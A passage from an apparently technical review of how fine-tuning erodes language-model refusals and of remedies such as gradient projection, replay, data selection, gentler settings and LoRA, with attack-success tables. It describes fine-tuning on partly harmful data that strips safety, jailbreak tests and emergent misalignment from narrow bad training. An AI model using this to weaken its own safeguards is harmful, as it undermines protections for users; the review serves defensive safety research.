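where the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane. The method recomputes U every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised training. To first order, the remaining update changes neither reference loss, and no other direction with that property lowers the safety loss faster.

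OGPSA removes agreement between the safety and reference gradients as well as conflict. Suppose the safety gradient is (0, 2) and the only reference gradient is (3, 1). Their dot product is positive, so PCGrad would leave them unchanged, and a step on safety would also improve the reference task. OGPSA changes the safety gradient to (−0.6, 1.8), which loses that improvement.

Sun and colleagues gave two instruction-tuned models further safety training on 10,000 examples, first supervised and then with DPO. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. StrongREJECT measures safety under two kinds of jailbreak, SimpleQA asks short factual questions, IFEval tests precise instruction-following, and AdvGLUE contains language tasks with misleading changes to the text. Higher is better throughout:

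| Training | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | IFEval | AdvGLUE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Safety only | 95.5 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Safety mixed with general data | 73.2 | 3.5 | 56.9 | 74.9 | 70.9 |
| Safety with OGPSA | 97.1 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 70.6 |

OGPSA recovered almost all the lost instruction-following ability and about half the lost performance on AdvGLUE, without reducing safety on StrongREJECT. In Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered about 60% of the lost instruction-following ability, but the StrongREJECT score fell from 99.9 to 94.5.

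Sun and colleagues report the average relative change across ten benchmarks, which makes OGPSA's benefit look broader than it is. OGPSA raises this average from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen, but SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of those 8.8 points, because its rise from 0.5% to 3.0% is large relative to its starting score of 3.3%. Some of the original drop on SimpleQA may be over-refusal, if the safety-trained model declined factual questions. Sun and colleagues did not check this, since they used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest.

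Mixing in general data was a weak baseline because Sun and colleagues tried only one mixture, with 10,000 general examples and 10,000 safety examples. In supervised training, the general examples raised the number of input tokens from 4.0 million to 25.2 million, so they made up about 84% of the text. A smaller share of general data might have protected the model's abilities with less damage to safety.

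Two ablations with DPO on Qwen are better evidence that the gradients matter. Ordinary safety training had lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.3% to 1.6%. In the first ablation, the score was only 1.9% with projection against the helpfulness gradient alone, but 3.2% with projection against the truthfulness gradient, so the protection depended on which ability the reference gradient represented. In the second, the score was 3.4% when the researchers recomputed both reference gradients every five steps, but 1.5% when they computed them only once, at the start. One would expect this if the harmful overlap develops as the weights move.

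Some of OGPSA's effects do not follow from its theory. Removing part of the safety gradient should, if anything, make a model learn safety more slowly. Yet with DPO, OGPSA raised Qwen's StrongREJECT score from 63.6 to 72.6, while Llama's fell from 97.7 to 85.9. Sun and colleagues leave measurements of gradient conflict to future work, so it is unclear how often the projection removed a real conflict and how often it removed a change that would have helped both objectives.

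## Remedies that limit forgetting

If refusals weaken because of catastrophic forgetting, a remedy can keep training the model on refusals or keep it close to its earlier behaviour, without having to find opposing gradients. Most such methods come from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on a series of tasks without it losing the ability to do earlier ones.

### Replaying safety examples

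Replay mixes examples from earlier training into later training. Alssum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, which found that safety examples could maintain safe behaviour while making up no more than 5% of the new data. Larger shares could make a model refuse harmless requests.

Plain replay trains the model on the text of a refusal. Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores the safety-trained model's logits z for every possible next token. During fine-tuning it minimises

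L_user + λ · average of |f_θ(x) − z|²,

where f_θ(x) are the current model's logits on a stored safety example and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the safe model would begin a refusal with "I" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 35% of the time. Training on a refusal that begins with "I" makes "Sorry" less likely, whereas matching the logits preserves both openings.

Alssum and colleagues compared DER with five other methods from continual learning:

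- Refresh Learning replays refusals, and takes a small unlearning step before each update.
- A-GEM uses the stored safety examples only to project the user gradient when it conflicts with the safety gradient.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety examples. It penalises changes in the model's last hidden states on the user's own data.
- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to the safety loss's curvature along that weight.
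- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of the changes from the base model after safety training and after fine-tuning.

They trained the Llama-2-7B base model for safety on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics (GSM8K), film reviews (SST2) or Python code. The replay methods used safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. SafeInstr, Bianchi's method, simply mixes safety examples into the task data, while Lisa alternates between training on safety data and on task data. SafeLoRA projects the LoRA weight update, once training is finished, towards the difference in weights between a safe model and its base. In each cell below, the first number is the attack success rate (ASR) after training on harmless data, and the second is the ASR when 10% of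 the data were harmful. A dash means the case was not tested.

| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 76.7 | 6.2 / 78.3 | 46.4 / 86.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 2.3 | 0.7 / 5.9 | 0.5 / 1.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / – | 0.2 / – | 0.0 / – |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 16.6 | 1.6 / 15.0 | 0.4 / 6.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 2.7 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 4.3 / 4.3 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / – | 2.2 / – | 9.3 / – |
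| EWC | 44.8 / – | 1.6 / – | 8.7 / – |
| SafeInstr | – / 5.8 | – / 6.4 | – / 7.2 |
| Lisa | 0 / 1.8 | – / 6.6 | – / 1.2 |
| SafeLoRA | – / 24.4 | – / 72.4 | – / 35.5 |

With harmless data, every method that used stored safety examples kept the ASR below 2%. DER lowered accuracy on SST2 from 95.4% to 94.4% and on GSM8K from 24.8% to 22.0%, though the GSM8K difference could be due to chance with 500 test problems. Refresh Learning lowered SST2 accuracy by 8 points. Plain fine-tuning on GSM8K gave an ASR of 66%, far higher than Cao and colleagues found in most released chat models, perhaps because this model had started from a base version and had much less safety training to lose.

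A-GEM's success on harmless data doesn't show that gradient conflict started the forgetting. Projecting the gradient at every step also removes conflict that appears only after the weights have moved, so it can limit forgetting whatever the initial cause. The poisoned runs are more informative because the two objectives do conflict there. In those runs, A-GEM did clearly worse than SafeInstr on GSM8K and SST2, and about the same on code. Training on safety examples therefore worked at least as well as using them to remove the opposing part of the gradient.

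DER improved on SafeInstr by 0.5 to 5.5 points, so replay itself provided most of the protection and the stored logits added a little. SafeGrad's KL penalty has a similar purpose to the stored logits, but Yi and colleagues tested it only together with projection. DER's results suggest that such a penalty can work without projection.

EWC is a natural remedy to try if curvature causes the damage, but its penalty treats each weight separately. Suppose the safety loss is 5(a + b)², where a and b are the changes in two weights. Each weight then has a curvature of 10, and the penalty is 5a² + 5b². Increasing both weights by 1 raises the safety loss by 20 and the penalty by 10. Increasing one by 1 and decreasing the other by 1 also raises the penalty by 10, but leaves the safety loss unchanged. EWC can therefore limit learning of the new task without protecting safety. This may be why it left the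 ASR on GSM8K at 44.8% and lowered the score on code from 20.7% to 8.5%.

LwF's rates are identical in the harmless and poisoned runs on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error in one set. LwF's ASR jumped to 55.6% when 20% of the GSM8K data was harmful, while DER's reached only 4.8% with 30% harmful data. Cutting the number of stored examples from 250 to 50 raised DER's ASR from 2.3% to 3.5%.

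Alssum and colleagues repeated only the GSM8K experiment on other models. DER lowered the ASR from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B, with little change in accuracy. LwF cut Mistral's accuracy from 49.8% to 36.6%.

DER's main drawback may be over-refusal. After poisoned fine-tuning, models trained with DER refused 9 to 16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% for plain fine-tuning and 1 to 3% for LwF. Alssum and colleagues think the extra safety data made the model more sensitive. But they don't report a rate for the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so DER may only have preserved an existing tendency.

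### Choosing the safety examples

Replay can make a model less safe if the safety data are poor. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks and added one safety example for every hundred task examples. The table gives the average ASR:

| Model | No safety data | Random BeaverTails | Selected BeaverTails | Random Aegis | Selected Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
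| Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made every model worse, which Zhang and colleagues blame on noisy examples. Their method, DataRx, considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, so part of its advantage comes from leaving out other kinds of answer. But restricting the data to refusals was not enough. A baseline that sampled refusals evenly across categories of harm left Llama at 27.9% with BeaverTails, still above the rate with no safety data.

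DataRx selects examples whose refusals the model does not already give. It scores an answer by how much closer the answer's internal representation is to the average refusal than to the average harmful answer. It then subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the example's refusal, and keeps the examples with the largest difference. A cruder test supports the idea. Training on requests that a model had answered unsafely protected it better than training on requests it had already refused, even when all the example answers were the same sentence.

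Outside developers rarely have a model's original safety data. *GR-SAP* (2026) instead uses generative replay, where the model answers a set of safety queries before fine-tuning and its answers serve as the replay data. This preserves the model's own way of refusing, but can preserve its mistakes too. In the DataRx experiments, a related method that used the target model to rewrite BeaverTails answers lowered Llama's attack success rate from 59.2% to 21.5%, but left Mistral, which was much less safe to begin with, at 82.2%.

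Harmless examples can limit over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) paired each harmful prompt in the safety data with a harmless prompt written to look like a jailbreak. In an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of similar harmless prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while the jailbreak success rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. The experiment tested safety training itself, but the same pairing could be useful in replay.

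### Gentler training

Developers who have no safety data, or do not want to add it, can try adjusting the training settings instead. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported damage comes from poor settings. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, changing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 16.0% to 4.6% when it was fine-tuned on Dolly, and from 18.5% to 8.1% when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca. These rates come from searching answers for refusal phrases, but scores from a language-model judge also improved.

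Kim and colleagues suggest that large, unstable steps carry the model out of a region of the weights where it stays safe. A simple model of plain gradient descent shows how this could happen without any extra learning. Each batch gives the average gradient plus noise. If the noise from one example has covariance Σ, then T steps with learning rate r and batch size B spread the weights with covariance r²TΣ/B. This adds roughly

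½ r²T · Tr(HΣ) / B

to the safety loss, where H is its curvature. Progress along the average gradient depends on rT. Ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate therefore cover the same distance with a tenth of the harm from noise. Doubling the batch size halves that harm. Gradient accumulation, which combines several batches before each update, has the same effect as a larger batch.

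Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement by averaging the weights during training:

θ_average ← η θ_average + (1 − η) θ.

The attack success rate fell to 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca, but the formula does not explain the drop. At η = 0.25, the setting that gave 2.7% in the comparison of η values, the original weights make up only 0.25¹⁰ of the average after ten steps, or about one part in a million. The average should therefore be almost the same as the current weights and no safer. The benefit probably depends on something in the implementation that the formula leaves out.

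The protection was also weaker against jailbreaks. On one set of them, weight averaging lowered the attack success rate from 57.5% to 37.3% for Llama, but only from 83.1% to 70.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

LoRA limits the change in another way, by training far fewer weights. Guo and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which changes all the weights but favours flat regions of the loss. Sharpness-aware methods seek weights θ that minimise

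max L(θ + ε), over small changes ε,

so that the loss stays low when the weights move slightly. ASAM adapts the size of ε to the scale of the weights. These are ASRs after 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 75.4 / 71.2 | 2.4 / 44.8 | 63.3 / 68.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples added | 59.6 / 67.6 | 11.0 / 31.2 | 42.1 / 49.4 |
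| Qwen, as released | 63.6 / 57.9 | 4.5 / 9.1 | 32.7 / 60.3 |
| Qwen, 10,000 added | 67.5 / 57.6 | 2.5 / 16.7 | 24.5 / 34.2 |

LoRA almost prevented the early forgetting, but its protection weakened with more data, especially on Llama. Guo and colleagues attribute this to accumulated drift. ASAM helped Qwen after 100 examples but did little for the released Llama model. One likely reason is that ASAM flattens the loss on the user's data, and that loss can be flat in directions where the safety loss is steep.

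The comparison is inexact because the methods used different settings. With 100 examples, full fine-tuning made 25 updates, LoRA 20 and ASAM 50, and LoRA also used a higher learning rate.

### Safety at equal task performance

Gentler training may look safer only because the model learns less. A model that learns nothing from the new data keeps all its refusals, so a comparison is fair only if the models perform equally well on the new task.

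Kim and colleagues anticipated this objection and trained for more epochs when they lowered the learning rate. On Dolly, the best settings scored 4.9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following, compared with 4.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. On Alpaca, they scored 4.7, compared with 5.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. But a chat model can already follow instructions before fine-tuning, so MT-Bench is a poor measure of what it learned from Dolly or Alpaca. Guo and colleagues' results have the same limitation. With LoRA, Llama's MMLU score after 100 examples was 68.2%, almost the original 68.6%, but a model that had learned nothing would also have kept its score.

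Tasks with definite answers allow a better check, and some of the evidence supports the objection. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, generally improved task accuracy but made the loss of safety much worse. A developer who tunes only for accuracy may therefore choose the less safe setting.

Other results show that a model can learn a task well and remain safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LoRA for five epochs and selected the version of each with the highest task accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 45.9% to 68.5% on GSM8K, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. On a set of science problems, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1% and its rate of harmful answers fell to 3.6%. Safety generally declined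 in the first two epochs and then recovered as accuracy continued to rise, but the researchers do not know why.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a loss of general ability can look like a loss of safety. Qwen models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, the automated judge, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The researchers therefore recommend checking whether the answers are coherent before interpreting a safety score.

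The same test gives mixed results for SafeLoRA. The comparison uses the most accurate version of each method. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on GSM8K, SafeLoRA reduced its rate of harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the science problems, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7%.

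How much a method interferes with learning depends partly on which data its penalty applies to. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly much more widely. They penalised KL divergence from the original model on the new training data. This prevented the misalignment, but the model also learned poorly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required very different answers from the original model's. LwF likewise restrains the model on the user's data, which may explain the large drop in Mistral's accuracy. DER applies its penalty only to safety prompts, so it leaves the model freer to change on the task.

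In the same experiments, mixing in ordinary instruction data let the models learn, but it protected them only moderately and made their answers less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by leaving out refusals and choosing examples that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did.

### Comparisons under one protocol

Developers of a remedy usually test it with their own models, data and judge. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, compared many remedies on harmless data with one LoRA recipe and the same tests. They measured the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests, so higher is better here:

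| Model and data | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad/Vaccine | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic adds back a safety vector. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal representations during training, and the study reports Vaccine and SafeGrad as one entry. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the fine-tuned model to make harmful answers less likely.

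SafeGrad/Vaccine and NPO ended above the original refusal rate in all four cases, so they may also have increased refusals of harmless requests. The average doesn't measure this because it includes only harmful requests. SafeGrad/Vaccine also scored 8.9 points higher than plain fine-tuning on GSM8K and 10.1 points higher on a law exam. However, if plain fine-tuning lowered those scores, a method that only reduced learning would also have scored higher.

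In Seth and colleagues' tests across model families, Lisa and AsFT barely improved on plain fine-tuning, and models trained with them refused at most 22% of harmful requests. Yet Lisa had been among the best methods in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. Seth and colleagues ran each test once with fixed settings, so the ranking of remedies may depend heavily on how researchers configure them.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) found similar inconsistency. SafeLoRA preserved safety when the data was harmless but failed when 5% of the examples were harmful, and AsFT worked on Llama-3.2-1B but failed badly on Llama-3.1-8B. Results for plain mixing also vary. Zhou and colleagues found that it helped little once the data included harmful examples, but Alssum and colleagues found that SafeInstr kept the ASR near 6% in their poisoned runs.

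Each arrow in the table below shows the change from plain fine-tuning to the remedy within one study, so figures in different rows are not comparable. A dash means that the studies discussed here give no comparable figure.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Study and data | Unsafe answers | Task performance | Over-refusal | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in safety examples | Refusals fade without practice | Zhang and colleagues: harmless; others: poisoned | 20.2% → 7.5% (Llama, Aegis) | Mostly within 2 points | Usually rises as safety improves | 59.2% unsafe with random BeaverTails |
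| DER | Keeping earlier outputs keeps refusals | Alssum and colleagues: harmless and poisoned | 66.0% → 0.5% (harmless GSM8K) | 24.8% → 22.0% | 1.3% → 14.4% (poisoned) | None clear with up to 30% harmful data |
| LwF | Stable representations keep refusals | Alssum and colleagues: harmless and poisoned | 66.0% → 2.7% (harmless GSM8K) | 24.8% → 20.4% | 1.3% → 3.0% (poisoned) | 55.6% unsafe with 20% harmful data |
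| Gentler settings | Large, noisy steps do the damage | Kim and colleagues: harmless | 16.0% → 4.6% | MT-Bench 4.5 → 4.9 | Score on harmless prompts 80.5 → 74.8 | 49% unsafe on jailbreaks |
| Weight averaging | Smoother training keeps refusals | Kim and colleagues: harmless | 16.0% → 2.7% | MT-Bench 4.5 → 4.3 | Score on harmless prompts 80.5 → 80.0 | 71% unsafe on jailbreaks (Qwen) |
| LoRA | Training fewer weights limits damage | Guo and colleagues: harmless | 75.4% → 2.4% (100 examples) | – | Kim and colleagues: score on harmless prompts 80.5 → 73.3 | 44.8% unsafe after 5,000 examples |
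| ASAM | Flatter regions are safer | Guo and colleagues: harmless | 75.4% → 63.3% (100 examples) | – | – | Little protection on released Llama |
| SafeGrad | Opposing gradients cause the loss | Yi and colleagues: poisoned; Seth and colleagues: harmless | 49.4% → 4.0% (poisoned) | 94.3% → 93.7% | – | Almost four times the memory and time |
| RESTA | Safety is a direction in the weights | Bhardwaj and colleagues: harmless | 33.6% → 13.2% | Mathematics unchanged | – | Topic-sorting accuracy fell from 63% to 25% in a later test |
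| Merging with the original | A smaller change does less damage | Farn and colleagues: harmless | 38.9% → 4.1% (Llama, medical) | Better in seven of eight cases | – | Little effect on Qwen |
| SafeLoRA | The chat–base difference contains safety | Vishnubhotla and colleagues: harmless; others: poisoned | 6.9% → 3.2% (Llama, GSM8K) | 68.5% → 67.8% | – | 72.4% unsafe on poisoned SST2 |
| AsFT | Safe changes follow the chat–base difference | *AsFT*: poisoned; Seth and colleagues: harmless | 35.5% → 6.9% (poisoned) | 63.1% → 65.6% | – | Barely beat plain fine-tuning on harmless data |
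| Protecting the first tokens | Refusals depend on how answers begin | Qi and colleagues: harmless | 23.4% → 3.2% | Hardly changed | – | Weaker than AsFT on poisoned data |
| Repair with a few refusals | The model can quickly relearn refusals | Guo and colleagues: harmless | 75.4% → 0% (ten examples) | – | – | BoolQ score fell 10.6 points in one case |
| NPO | Training against harmful answers restores refusals | Seth and colleagues: harmless | Refusals 13.6% → 99.1% | – | – | – |
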